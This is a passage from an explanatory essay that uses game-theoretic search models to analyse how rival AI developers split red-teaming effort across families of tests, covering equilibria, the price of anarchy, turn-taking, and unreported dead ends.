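The best plans still fail a quarter of the time, which the developers could fix by searching more but not by rearranging their searches. If each examined two, the sum of Kᵢ/Mᵢ would be 3 × 2/4 = 1.5, enough to cover all eight families. Adding a fourth developer with time for one family would also be enough, since 4 × 1/4 = 1, even if it knew only a feature that another developer already knew.

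If some families matter more than others, the best plans omit the two with the lowest expected value to society. The developers can leave out any two because every set of six families passes the compatibility test. A single family belongs to three of the six cells, any two cover at least four between them, any three or four cover at least five, and any five or six cover all six.

### How the model differs from red-teaming

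Of the model's assumptions, the common prior matters least. Bavly and colleagues say that all their results still hold, with minor changes to the proofs, if the players have different priors or if some can search only certain locations. For example, a developer without biosecurity experts might be unable to test for biological risks.

The assumption of a single prize is harder to drop, and the paper leaves games with several prizes to future research. If two models share many flaws, learning that one flaw lies in a particular area doesn't rule out others elsewhere, so a developer might have good reason to search outside its cell. The paper also leaves open how private information would work in a game with several rounds, where players could learn from earlier searches.

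The model also assumes that the location of the prize determines every player's signal, so a signal can be vague but not wrong. A red team's information is usually less reliable. Attacks that succeeded against an earlier AI model suggest where the next one may be weak, but the developer may have fixed those weaknesses since.

Unreliable signals make the calculation harder. In the original model, a player's plan to search a location after a given signal either covers that location or doesn't. If the signal can vary while the prize stays in the same place, the same plan covers the location only some of the time, and two players' chances of covering it can no longer simply be added together.

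In Nakajima's example with sixteen boxes and eight searchers, each searcher gets a clue that points to the right box only 20% of the time. Nakajima compares the searchers with a planner who sees all the clues and assigns the boxes, but notes that this changes both what is known and who decides. How well the searchers could do if they agreed on plans but kept their clues private remains an open question.

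By his figures, if each searcher opens the box its own clue names, they find the target with probability 0.832, while the planner finds it with probability 0.859. The first-best must lie between the two, so keeping the clues private lowers the probability of finding the target by at most 0.027, compared with 0.25 in the three-coins example.

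## When does self-interested search reach the best outcome?

The first-best assumes that searchers follow whatever plans serve society best, but real searchers usually pursue their own rewards. Bavly and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every search game with two properties still has a pure equilibrium that attains the first-best. The first property, *ordinal consistency*, means that a player and society never rank two locations in opposite orders by expected value. The second, *solitary-search dominance*, means that a player prefers searching any location alone to sharing another location or leaving capacity idle. In a pure equilibrium nobody randomises, so each player's plan fixes which locations to search after each signal.

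The *price of stability* (the first-best payoff divided by the payoff of the best equilibrium) is 1. The theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria, and it may not hold if the players search in turn.

### The two conditions

As before, p(x) is the prior probability of location *x* and v(x) is what society gains from a prize found there. Let wᵢ(x, m) be player *i*'s reward when *m* players, including *i*, find the prize at *x*. Both conditions compare only locations in the same cell, meaning those the player still considers possible after seeing its signal.

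A game is ordinally consistent if, for any two locations *x* and *y* in the same cell of any player *i*,

if p(x) × wᵢ(x, 1) < p(y) × wᵢ(y, 1), then p(x) × v(x) ≤ p(y) × v(y).

In other words, if a player would rather search *y* alone than *x* alone, society must agree or be indifferent. The player can value a find much more or much less than society does, as long as the player's ranking of locations doesn't contradict society's. This condition always holds if players value every find exactly as society does. It also holds if every location has the same expected value to society, because society is then indifferent between them.

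For solitary-search dominance, let q(x) be the probability that the player assigns to *x* after seeing its signal, and let cᵢ(k) be its cost of making *k* searches. Any two locations *x* and *y* in the same cell must satisfy a sharing inequality and a cost inequality:

q(x) × wᵢ(x, 1) ≥ q(y) × wᵢ(y, 2)

q(x) × wᵢ(x, 1) ≥ cᵢ(Kᵢ) − cᵢ(Kᵢ − 1).

The sharing inequality means that the player would rather have its least attractive location to itself than share its most attractive one with another player. Sharing with more players is no better, since rewards never rise with the number of finders. The cost inequality means that even the least attractive location is worth the cost of the player's last search. Because costs are convex, the last search is the most expensive, so the earlier ones must be worthwhile too.

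Suppose that searching is free and two finders split the reward equally. The cost inequality then always holds, and the sharing inequality becomes

q(x) × wᵢ(x, 1) ≥ ½ × q(y) × wᵢ(y, 1).

So no location that a player considers possible can be worth more than twice as much to it as another. If each of two finders instead keeps a share *r* of the full reward, the limit is 1/*r*:

| Share of the reward each of two finders keeps | Most that one location can be worth, relative to another in the same cell |
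|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0.75 | 1.33 times as much |
| 0.9 | 1.11 times as much |
| 1 | the same |

When *r* is 1, a player loses nothing if a rival searches the same location, so it has no reason to avoid its favourite. The condition then holds only if all the locations in a cell are equally attractive.

Private information can make the condition easier to meet. Suppose two players split the reward equally, and the prize is in one of four locations, two with probability 0.4 each and two with probability 0.1 each. Without private information, a likely location is worth four times as much as an unlikely one, which is too large a difference to meet the condition. But if each player learns which pair contains the prize, the two locations in that pair are worth the same, so the condition is met.

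### Can players keep improving forever?

To prove the theorem, Bavly and colleagues imagine that the players change their plans one at a time, and that each change raises the payoff of the player who makes it. If no player can improve any further, they have reached an equilibrium. But they might instead keep returning to the same plans.

Searchers in Nakajima's game can't move in circles if they share the same beliefs and split the prize equally. The game is then a *potential game*, which means that when a searcher moves to increase its expected reward, a single number rises by the same amount. That number is the sum, over all boxes, of the box's probability times 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of searchers at the box. For example, if a searcher leaves a box with probability 0.2, which it shared with one other, for an empty box with probability 0.15, its expected reward rises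 from 0.1 to 0.15. The sum also rises by 0.05, because it gains 0.15 at the new box and loses half of 0.2 at the old one. There are only finitely many ways to arrange the searchers, so the sum can't keep rising forever, and searchers who move only when they gain must eventually stop.

If players value the same location differently, there may be no such number. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied games in which each player chooses one option and gains less from it as more players choose it, by an amount that varies from player to player. He proved that players who keep switching to their best available option can cycle, but that from any starting point at least one sequence of such switches leads to an equilibrium. Game theorists call a game *weakly acyclic* if some sequence of improving switches leads to an equilibrium from any starting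 point. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) shows that the number of switches needed in Milchtaich's games is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

Search games are more complicated, because players have signals and may make several searches at increasing cost. Bavly and colleagues prove that these games are weakly acyclic too. They divide each player into *units*, one for each search it could make after each signal. Since costs are convex, a player that can gain by changing several units at once can gain by changing just one, so it is enough to find plans in which no player can gain by changing a single unit.

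The proof adds the units one at a time. Suppose a group of units is already settled, meaning none can improve by moving, and a new unit moves from location A to its best option, location B. B now has one unit too many and A has one too few. The proof handles these two disturbances separately.

It begins by placing an imaginary searcher at A to fill the gap. B is now more crowded, so a unit there may gain by leaving. If it moves to its best option, C, then C has the extra searcher, and a unit there may gain by leaving in turn. Each unit gains by moving, and its reward at the new location can't later fall below what it was on arrival, because the location already had the extra searcher then. No unit ever returns to its earlier, lower reward, so the chain can't repeat and must end.

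The proof then removes the imaginary searcher. If a unit has moved to A in the meantime, it fills the gap and every unit in the group is settled. Otherwise, some unit may gain by moving to A, which leaves a gap where it came from, and another unit may gain by filling that gap. This second chain of moves ends for the same reason as the first. The group now has one more settled unit, and repeating the process settles all of them.

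### Why the improvements don't harm society

The rest of the proof is short. Start from a set of plans that attains the first-best, and follow a sequence of improvements to an equilibrium. Each step changes one search after one signal, so there are only three cases:

- **An idle unit starts searching.** Every location that was covered before is still covered, so the social payoff can't fall.
- **A player leaves a location that it was sharing.** Someone else still covers that location, so again the social payoff can't fall.
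- **A player leaves a location that it was searching alone.** It can't gain by joining another player, because of the sharing inequality, or by stopping, because of the cost inequality. So it must be moving to a location that nobody else is searching and that it values more. By ordinal consistency, society values the new location at least as much as the old one.

The social payoff started at its maximum and never fell, so the equilibrium at the end of the sequence also attains the first-best.

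For example, suppose two developers can each examine one of three families of tests, A, B and C, which have the same expected value to society. Searching is free, and developers who make the same discovery split the reward. Developer 1's expected rewards for searching alone are 6 in A, 5 in B and 4 in C, while developer 2's are 4 in A, 5 in B and 6 in C. Neither developer values any family more than twice as much as another, so both conditions hold.

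If developer 1 starts in C and developer 2 in A, they attain the first-best, because they cover two families and two searches can't cover more. But this is not an equilibrium. Developer 1 gains by moving to B, developer 2 then gains by moving to C, and developer 1 gains again by moving to A. Each developer now has its favourite family, and together they covered two families at every step.

The argument still holds when players have private signals because, in the model, the prize's location determines every player's signal. A player that knows its rivals' plans can therefore tell who would search a given location if the prize were there, even without knowing what signals they have received. If signals were unreliable, as a red team's usually are, a player might be alone at a location only some of the time. The three cases wouldn't cover that possibility, so the proof doesn't directly apply.

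In the example with three developers and eight families, each developer knows one feature of the flaw, and the best plans find it with probability 3/4. Suppose that finding the flaw alone is worth 1 and joint finders split that reward. Under the best plans, each developer searches its chosen family alone, for an expected reward of 1/4. It considers three other families possible. Switching to the one that no rival searches would also yield 1/4, and switching to either of the two that rivals already search would yield only 1/8. No developer would gain by changing its plan, so the best plans are an equilibrium even though each developer cares only about its own reward.

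### What goes wrong without each condition

Without solitary-search dominance, players may all crowd into the same location. In the example with two locations whose probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, both players and society prefer the likelier location, so ordinal consistency holds. But the likelier location is worth twice as much as the other, so solitary-search dominance fails if each joint finder keeps more than half of the reward. With a share of 0.6, a player's expected rewards are:

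| | Rival searches the likelier location | Rival searches the other location |
|---|---|---|
| Player searches the likelier location | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Player searches the other location | 0.333 | 0.200 |

Searching the likelier location is the better choice for each developer whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to search there. The price of stability is therefore 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5.

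The players themselves might want to avoid crowding, since a binding agreement to toss a coin for the likelier location would raise each player's expected reward from 0.4 to 1/2. But if each joint finder keeps more than three quarters of the reward, each player expects more than 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 from crowding. They would then have no reason to make such an agreement, even though society would gain from it.

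Without ordinal consistency, even a single player can search the wrong location. Bavly and colleagues give an example in which one player can make one free search:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the prize | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Value to society if found | 2 | 1 |
| Value to the player if found | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value to society | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Expected value to the player | 1 | 0.75 |

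The player searches location 1, but society would do better if the player searched location 2. Both value a find in location 1 more, but the player values it four times as much as a find in location 2, while society values it only twice as much. Location 2 is three times as likely to hold the prize, which makes it the better choice for society but not for the player. So a developer and the public could agree on which failure modes are the most serious and still disagree about whether to look for a serious but unlikely one or a milder but more likely one.

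These examples show that the theorem needs both conditions, but a game that violates one of them may still have a first-best equilibrium. Suppose that a prize is in one of three locations with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and that two uninformed players can search one location each and split the reward equally if both find it. The least likely location is worth a tenth of the most likely one, so solitary-search dominance fails. But if the players search the two most likely locations, neither gains by switching. The player in the second location expects 0.45, but would expect only 0.25 by joining the other player. This equilibrium is first-best, and the third location doesn't affect it because neither player would search there.

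### If players and society disagree about priorities

If solitary-search dominance holds but ordinal consistency fails, there is still an equilibrium in which the players cover as many locations as any plans could, as Bavly and colleagues prove in Corollary 2.

The proof replaces society with an imaginary one that values a find at each location *x* at 1/p(x). Every location then has an expected value of 1, so ordinal consistency must hold, and by Theorem 1 some equilibrium is best for the imaginary society. Since that society values every location equally, its best outcome covers the most locations. The players' rewards have not changed, so the same plans are also an equilibrium of the original game.

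If some combination of the players' plans covers every location, then there is at least one equilibrium in which the players are certain to find the prize, however much their priorities differ from society's. This would apply to the ten developers that can each narrow a flaw down to ten families and examine one of them, provided that solitary-search dominance holds.

If developers can't search every family of tests, they may leave out the ones that matter most to society. Suppose the expected values of three families are 6, 3 and 1 to society, but 1, 1.2 and 1.4 to each of two developers. Each developer can examine one family, and joint finders split the reward. In every equilibrium, the developers search the second and third families, because a developer in the first would always move to whichever of the other two was free. They cover as many families as they can, but the social payoff is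 4, whereas searching the first and second families would yield 9.

### When society counts the cost of searching

Theorem 1 does not count the players' search costs. If those costs are subtracted from society's gain, the two conditions are no longer sufficient. In an example from Bavly and colleagues, a prize worth 1 is in the only possible location, and each search costs 0.1. A second search is wasted, but if two players search and split the prize, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so neither wants to stop.

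The waste grows with the number of players. With nine, each still expects to gain 1/9 − 0.1, or about 0.01, so all nine search and together spend 0.9 to find a prize worth 1.

The trouble is that the players have nowhere else to search. Proposition 3 of the paper restores the guarantee by adding two conditions. One is that searching is always worth its cost to society. For any location *x* and any cell of any player *i*, this requires

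p(x) × v(x) ≥ p(cell) × (cᵢ(Kᵢ) − cᵢ(Kᵢ − 1)).

The probability of the cell appears because a player spends effort on a search only when it gets the signal that prompts it. The other condition is that some set of plans is *redundancy-free*, meaning that every player uses its full capacity after every signal and no two players search the same location.

To prove the proposition, Bavly and colleagues compare redundancy-free plans with plans that are best for society. If the best plans cover a location that the redundancy-free plans omit, they take the player that covers it in the best plans and move one of its searches there. They show that repeating this step can produce redundancy-free plans that cover everything the best plans cover. The new plans may use capacity that the best plans left idle, but each additional search covers a new location and is worth its cost, so the new plans are just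 as good for society. From then on, players can improve their own payoffs only by moving searches to empty locations, and ordinal consistency keeps these moves from lowering the social payoff.

Some set of plans is redundancy-free if the sum of Kᵢ/mᵢ is at most 1, where mᵢ is the number of locations in player *i*'s smallest cell. Suppose there are eight families of tests, and each developer has one search and knows one feature, which divides the families into two cells of four. Four such developers meet the condition, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. With five, the plans would include ten searches, one per cell for each developer, across eight families, so some would overlap.

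Suppose the flaw is worth 1 to society, each search costs 0.1, and a finder's reward is 1, split equally among joint finders. If four developers cover all eight families, society gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A fifth developer could join another in searching any family it considers possible and expect 1/4 × 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.025. It would therefore search too, reducing society's payoff to 0.5 without finding anything the others would miss.

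Better information can also raise the first-best without improving the equilibrium. Suppose that a prize worth 1 is in one of two equally likely locations, and that two players can each make one search at a cost of 0.1. If neither knows which location holds the prize, they can search one each, which always finds it and gives society 0.8, the most that any plan could achieve. If both know where the prize is, society could get 0.9 by having only one of them search. But each expects 0.4 from searching even if the other does too, so both search and society still gets 0.8.

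Bavly and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds when players don't have room to avoid each other, if the expected reward for a shared search is always below its cost. In the example with one location, this would happen if a search cost 0.6. A player that joined another would expect 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so only one would search.

### Does another searcher always help?

Under the conditions of Theorem 1, adding a searcher that also meets those conditions never lowers the payoff of the best equilibrium. Some equilibrium attains the first-best both before and after the searcher is added, and the first-best can't fall because the original searchers could keep their plans. With eight families of tests and developers that each know one feature, the best equilibrium finds the flaw with probability 1/4 for one developer, 1/2 for two, 3/4 for three and 1 for four. A fifth developer leaves the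 probability at 1. If society counts costs, however, an extra searcher can do harm, as the fifth developer did above.

Economists who study innovation contests often recommend limiting the number of competitors. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) modelled research tournaments in which the best innovation wins a fixed prize. He concluded that the sponsor shouldn't admit everyone, because each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants rises. In *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, Che and Gale (2003) found that inviting just two suppliers is best in a large class of contests.

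Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, considered an organiser who can admit only the most able of *n* applicants. To maximise the highest individual effort, the organiser should admit two and give the whole prize to the winner. The advantage over admitting everyone grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. To maximise total effort instead, when effort has a linear cost, the best shortlist can be much longer, but it should include no more than about 32% of a large field.

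Extra contestants can make the result worse. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), each contestant pays to draw ideas of random quality until it gets one it is willing to submit, and the best submission wins the prize. If contestants can draw as often as they like, each accepts an idea with probability *Nc/W*, where *N* is the number of contestants, *c* is the cost of a draw and *W* is the prize.

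Suppose the prize is 100 and each draw costs 1. With two contestants, each searches until it finds an idea in the top 2%, which takes 50 draws on average. With ten, each stops at an idea in the top 10%, which takes 10 draws on average. Total spending averages 100 either way, but two contestants produce a slightly better best idea, which ranks at the 99.33rd percentile on average, compared with the 99.09th for ten.

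This argument for small contests does not always hold. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that Taylor left out a term in calculating how effort responds to the number of contestants. If each contestant can make only a few draws and the draws cost little, adding a rival can make every contestant more selective, up to a point. Larger contests can also be best when the number of draws is limited and exceptional ideas are much better than ordinary ones. Koh (2017), in *Incentive and sampling effects in procurement auctions with endogenous number of bidders*, describes a similar trade-off, in which adding firms reduces each firm's effort but raises the chance that one of them produces something of high quality.

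In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 people in 755 software contests that assigned competitors at random. Most participants did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better.

Search games give a different answer because rivals don't discourage players in the same way. A rival in a contest reduces the expected return on all of a contestant's effort, whereas a rival in a search game with solitary-search dominance reduces the return only at the locations it searches. Every player still finds it worthwhile to use its full capacity wherever it can search alone, so a new rival may change where a player searches but gives it no reason to search less while there are locations no one else is searching.

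The contest models might describe AI developers better if developers would cut their red-teaming when rivals did more. Bavly and colleagues leave open whether adding players can make the best equilibrium worse in a search game that doesn't meet their conditions.

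## Why can separate search still settle on a worse allocation?

A game that meets both conditions of Theorem 1 has an equilibrium that attains the first-best, but the players may settle on a different one. Bavly and colleagues give an example with four equally likely locations and two players, who can each make one free search. Player 1 learns only whether the prize is in location 1, while player 2 learns whether it is in the first two locations or the last two. If both find the prize, they split the reward equally. Here are two of the game's equilibria:

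| | Better equilibrium | Worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, if the prize is in location 1 | searches 1 | searches 1 |
| Player 1, if the prize is elsewhere | searches 3 | searches 2 |
| Player 2, if the prize is in the first two | searches 2 | searches 1 |
| Player 2, if the prize is in the last two | searches 4 | searches 4 |
| Chance of finding the prize | 1 | 0.75 |

In the worse equilibrium, both players find a prize in location 1, and neither finds one in location 3. Player 2 can't gain by leaving location 1, because the only alternative its signal allows is location 2, which player 1 already searches. Player 1 could move from location 2 to location 3, but it would expect the same reward there.

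Both players would prefer the better equilibrium, where each expects half of the reward instead of three eighths, and it is only two moves away. If player 1 moved to location 3, player 2 would gain by moving from location 1 to location 2. But player 1 gains nothing by moving first unless it can count on player 2 to follow.

The price of stability is 1 here, because the better equilibrium attains the first-best. The *price of anarchy* is the first-best payoff divided by the payoff of the worst equilibrium, here 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Theorem 1 does not limit the price of anarchy, so Bavly and colleagues consider the theorem more compelling where society can steer the players towards the best equilibrium.

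The players get stuck in this example because they have different private information. If they had none, and each strictly preferred any empty location to a shared one, nobody would stay in a shared location while another was empty. With private information, the players sharing a location may have already ruled out the empty one. Two AI developers could get stuck in the same way, with each testing sensibly given what the other was doing and both leaving out the same family of tests.

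### How much can a bad equilibrium lose?

Larger losses are possible when the theorem's conditions fail, but they are limited if the searchers have the same beliefs, search one location each and split the prize equally. Nakajima proves that the price of anarchy for *N* such searchers is at most 2 − 1/*N*, a result he credits to Gairing, who proved it in 2009 for a broader class of games. The limit is 1.5 for two searchers, 1.67 for three and 1.9 for ten. Because it is always below 2, even the worst equilibrium gives the searchers more than half of their best possible chance.

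To see why, suppose each searcher is assigned a different one of the *N* most likely locations, which together give the first-best. A searcher that moved to its assigned location, which holds the prize with probability *p*, would expect *p* if nobody else were there. Otherwise it would share the prize with at most *N* − 1 others, so it would expect at least *p*/*N*, which falls short of *p* by at most (1 − 1/*N*) × *p*.

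In an equilibrium nobody gains by moving, so each searcher must already expect at least this much. Now add up the expected rewards of all the searchers. Finders always share out the whole prize, so the total equals W, the chance that somebody finds it. The shortfalls arise only at assigned locations that somebody already searches, and the combined probability of those locations can't exceed W. Therefore

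W ≥ first-best − (1 − 1/*N*) × W,

which means that the first-best is at most (2 − 1/*N*) × W.

Nakajima shows that the searchers can lose this much if one location acts as a decoy. Suppose there are three developers, and one family of tests contains the flaw with probability 1/2 while three other families each contain it with probability 1/6. If all three developers examine the most likely family, each has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A developer that moved to another family would also expect 1/6, so none gains by moving. Together they find the flaw with probability 1/2, but if they examined three different families, including the most likely one, they would find it with probability 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. The ratio is 5/3, exactly the limit for three searchers.

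The developers can do a little better in another equilibrium, in which two examine the most likely family and the third examines one of the others. They then find the flaw with probability 2/3. But the best plan is not an equilibrium, because a developer alone in an unlikely family could raise its expected payoff from 1/6 to 1/4 by joining the developer in the most likely one.

Even the equilibrium with probability 2/3 disappears if the decoy becomes slightly more likely to contain the flaw. Let the probabilities be 0.52 for the likeliest family and 0.16 for each of the others. A developer then has an expected payoff of at least 0.52/3, or about 0.173, from searching the likeliest family, even if both rivals search there too, and at most 0.16 from searching any other. All three therefore search the likeliest family and find the flaw with probability 0.52, although searching three different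 families would raise that to 0.84. Unlike the four-location example, this one has no better equilibrium, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy.

The limit also depends on joint finders splitting the reward equally. If each kept the full reward, three developers facing families with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would all examine the first. They would find the flaw with probability 0.34, whereas they would be certain to find it if each examined a different family. The price of anarchy is then about 2.9, and with more developers and more families it can come close to the number of developers. This case may be more relevant to developers that test mainly to make their own products safer.

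Searchers don't have to work out an equilibrium for the limit of 2 − 1/*N* to hold. Nakajima points out that it also applies to their average result when they play the game repeatedly and learn from experience, provided that each does at least as well in the long run as it would have by making any one choice every time. This is a more realistic description of companies that revise their test plans from one model to the next, although the limit would still apply only if they had the same beliefs and split the reward equally.

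### Searchers who choose at random

Identical searchers may have no way of deciding who goes where, even when a perfect division of the work is an equilibrium. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of *N* locations, *N* searchers are certain to find it by going to one location each, and nobody gains by moving. But if they must all follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to pick a location at random. They all miss the prize with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.37, as *N* grows.

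| Searchers and locations | Chance of finding the prize by random choice | First-best divided by this chance | Limit on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 0.656 | 1.52 | 1.88 |
| Very many | 0.632 | 1.58 | 2.00 |

The ratio in the third column tends to *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58. Random choice wastes more here than with eight searchers and sixteen boxes because the searchers are more crowded and choose the same box more often. In that earlier case, random choice lost about a fifth of the attainable value.

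If some locations are more likely than others, searchers who follow the same rule favour the more likely ones and may ignore some of the rest. They spread their choices so that every location they use offers the same expected reward, after allowing for collisions. They never use a location that would offer less than this even to a searcher who went there alone. Nakajima gives a general method for calculating how often they choose each location.

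For example, suppose two developers can choose among three families of tests, which would reveal a flaw with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each developer picks the first family seven times in eight and the second one time in eight. Its expected reward is about 0.28 from either family, more than it could get from the third. Together, the developers find the flaw with probability 0.5625. But if one took the first family and the other took the second, they would find it with probability 0.8, and neither would have a reason to switch.

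Nakajima says that searchers need role labels, conventions or an order of moves to reach such an equilibrium. Well-known differences between AI developers might serve as labels. If one company were known for its biosecurity testing and another for testing automated agents, each could leave the other's speciality until last. This would work only if each company believed that the other would cover its own speciality, and both cared whether the other found the flaw.

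### What happens when searchers take turns?

Having players move in sequence can also lead to a worse allocation. Bavly and colleagues show this with an example in which a prize is in one of three locations, with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Player 1 has no private information, while player 2 learns whether the prize is in location 1. Each can make one free search, and players who find the prize together split the reward.

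If the players search at the same time, player 2 searches location 1 whenever its signal points there. Player 1 would have to share any prize it found in location 1, so it searches location 2 or 3 instead. When player 2's signal rules out location 1, player 2 searches whichever of locations 2 and 3 player 1 does not. They are certain to find the prize.

If player 1 instead goes first, it no longer has to share, because any prize it finds is gone before player 2 starts. It therefore searches location 1, the likeliest. If it finds nothing, player 2 searches location 2, and nobody searches location 3. By searching location 1 rather than location 2, player 1 raises its own chance of winning by only 0.02, but it lowers the chance that either player finds the prize by 0.32, from 1 to 0.35 + 0.33 = 0.68. Player 2's information is no longer useful, because player 1 has already searched the one location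 that player 2 could have identified with certainty. The result is the same whether or not player 2 can see where player 1 searched.

The loss depends on who goes first. If player 2 went first, it would search location 1 when told that the prize was there and location 2 otherwise. Player 1 could then find the prize in location 3 if it was there, so the two players together would again be certain to find it.

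AI developers release models at different times, so the version with turns may describe them better. The example matters most if developers compete for credit. If they search to repair their own models, going first is less of an advantage.

### Racing a rival that you can't see

The players so far have had only one chance to search. In a longer race, they also have to choose the order in which to look. Fershtman and Rubinstein (1997), in *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures*, studied two players who search *N* equally likely boxes for a prize that goes only to the first to find it. Each player first buys search units, each of which can open one box per round. Each player sees how many units the other has bought, but not which boxes the other opens.

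Giving each player half of the boxes would be efficient, but in most cases neither would keep to this plan. Suppose there are six boxes and each player can open one per round. Player 1 plans to open boxes 1, 2 and 3 and then, if necessary, 4, 5 and 6. If player 2 knows this, it can open box 2 in the first round, box 3 in the second, and so on, staying one box ahead of player 1. Player 2 would then win unless the prize was in box 1, so its chance of winning would be 5/6 instead of 1/2.

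Each player therefore has to be unpredictable. Fershtman and Rubinstein prove that if the search can last at least three rounds, then in every equilibrium each box is equally likely to be next in a player's order in every round. Each player then often opens boxes the other has already found empty. With six boxes and one unit each, they take an average of 2.53 rounds to find the prize, compared with 2 if they divided the boxes. One player searching alone would need an average of 3.5.

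The players also buy too many units. If a unit costs 0.06 and the prize is worth 1, each player buys eight (given enough boxes), and together they spend 0.96. One unit would eventually have found the prize for 0.06. When one box is slightly more likely than the rest to hold the prize, the players become worse at choosing where to start. A player that always opened the most likely box first would be too predictable, so neither player may open it in the first round.

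How far this applies to AI developers depends on what they are racing for. A developer that only wants to repair its own model has no reason to stay one step ahead of a rival, hide its plans, or avoid the rival's path. If two such developers both start with the most likely families, they may repeat each other's work in the same order.

Fershtman and Rubinstein note that players who could see which boxes were already open would avoid them. But letting rivals see each other's searches doesn't remove every inefficiency. Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, modelled two firms that choose in each period between two research projects, only one of which is right, after seeing each other's past choices. The equilibrium is efficient if the projects differ only in their chances of being right. If they also differ in some other way, such as cost, the firms may duplicate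 each other's work too much or too little.

Families of tests differ greatly in cost. Months of work with biosecurity experts cost much more than another run of an existing automated test. So, judging by the model, developers could still divide their effort badly even if they published which areas they had tested.

Rivals may also search the same places within a single period, even if they can see what was searched in all the earlier ones. In *Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016), two rivals look for treasure on an island and decide in each period how much of the unsearched area to cover. If they have no way to avoid overlapping within a period, competition reduces their expected profit to zero. If they can coordinate even slightly and the area is small enough, they search all of it and each expects to gain.

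Rivals sometimes do better when they can't watch each other. *Treasure game* describes a similar hunt with any number of players. When players can see what the others have searched, they crowd onto small islands and rely on one another to search the large ones. When they can't see this and are impatient enough, their search can be efficient. Publishing all red-teaming in progress could therefore create a new problem if developers responded by waiting for each other's results.

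### Dead ends that nobody reports

A search that finds nothing can save a rival from repeating it, but only if the rival hears about it. In the race with boxes, players can't respond to such news because they choose their whole search order in advance. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable discovery or a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safe line, which is less valuable but certain to succeed eventually. Everyone sees a success, but only the firm itself knows which line it is working on and whether it has reached a dead end.

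A firm that reaches a dead end on the risky line moves to the safe line and doesn't tell its rival. If it did, the rival would stop wasting time on the risky line and start competing for the safe one.

The rival can still learn something from the silence. Let μ be the initial probability that the risky line is good, and let λ be the rate at which the other firm gets results. If the line is good, the other firm is silent at time *t* only if it has had no result yet, which has probability e^(−λt). If the line is bad, it is also silent if it has found the dead end and not yet succeeded on the safe line. The probability of silence is then larger by a factor of 1 + λ*t*. By Bayes' rule, a firm that has had no result of its own should now think the risky line is good with probability

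μ / (1 + (1 − μ) × λ × *t*).

Each firm grows more pessimistic as time passes without news. In the equilibrium that Akcigit and Liu describe, the faster firm stays on the risky line until it gets a result, but the slower one eventually gives up, even if the line is good. In their example, which uses figures from the pharmaceutical industry, the slower firm initially believes there is a 17% chance that the risky line is good. After 36 months without news, its estimate has fallen to about 6%, and it switches to the safe line.

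Secrecy therefore wastes effort in two ways. Firms keep working on lines that a rival knows are dead ends, and they abandon lines that may still be good. In the pharmaceutical example, the two firms together spend an average of 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they share everything they learn. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million.

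Firms have a reason to hide dead ends even if the safe line is worth almost nothing. When Akcigit and Liu set its net return to just $1, the firms still kept quiet, and the expected loss was $19.3 million, or 12% of the best attainable value. Almost all of that loss came from repeated dead ends. Giving up early mattered much less in these calculations, although Akcigit and Liu note it would matter more if they included the harm to consumers from delayed drugs.

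In this model, the best plan has both firms work on the risky line until one of them gets a result, because that finds the answer sooner. Working on the same line becomes wasteful only once one firm knows the answer and the other doesn't.

AI developers could waste effort in the same way. Their short public summaries make it hard for a rival to learn which searches found nothing. If two models are similar enough, the rival may spend weeks on a family of tests that another company has already tried without success.

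Even without the drug companies' motive, AI developers may not report failed searches, because writing them up takes time and earns little credit, or because a list of what they have tested could help attackers work out what they haven't. Rivals get no warning in either case, but the motive affects how hard the practice would be to change. A company that keeps quiet only to save effort should need less persuasion than one that gains when its rival wastes time.

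The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a dead end is conclusive and applies to both firms. A red team that finds nothing may have missed a flaw, and its rival's model may have flaws that its own doesn't. In the 2026 competition on hidden instructions, attacks carried over much more readily from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. A failed search of a weak model may therefore suggest that a robust one would resist the same attacks, but developers can infer little about a weak model from a failed search of a robust one.

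New models can also make a failed search worth repeating. Suppose a red team has correctly established that a family of tests contains no flaw, and each new model has a 10% chance of introducing one there. The chance that the family contains a flaw is then 10% after one new model, 1 − 0.9² = 19% after two, and about 27% after three. If a family that nobody has examined has a 20% chance of containing a flaw, the searched family is almost as likely to contain one after two new models, so a developer that searches it again is no longer wasting its effort.

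Nobody has measured this rate for commercial models. In the experiment with 150 small models, even repeating a training run changed some of the prompts that worked, which suggests that the rate depends on how narrowly one defines a dead end. A report that a particular prompt failed could therefore be out of date after the next training run, while a report on a whole family of attacks might stay useful for longer.

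## When is a second search of the same place worth having?

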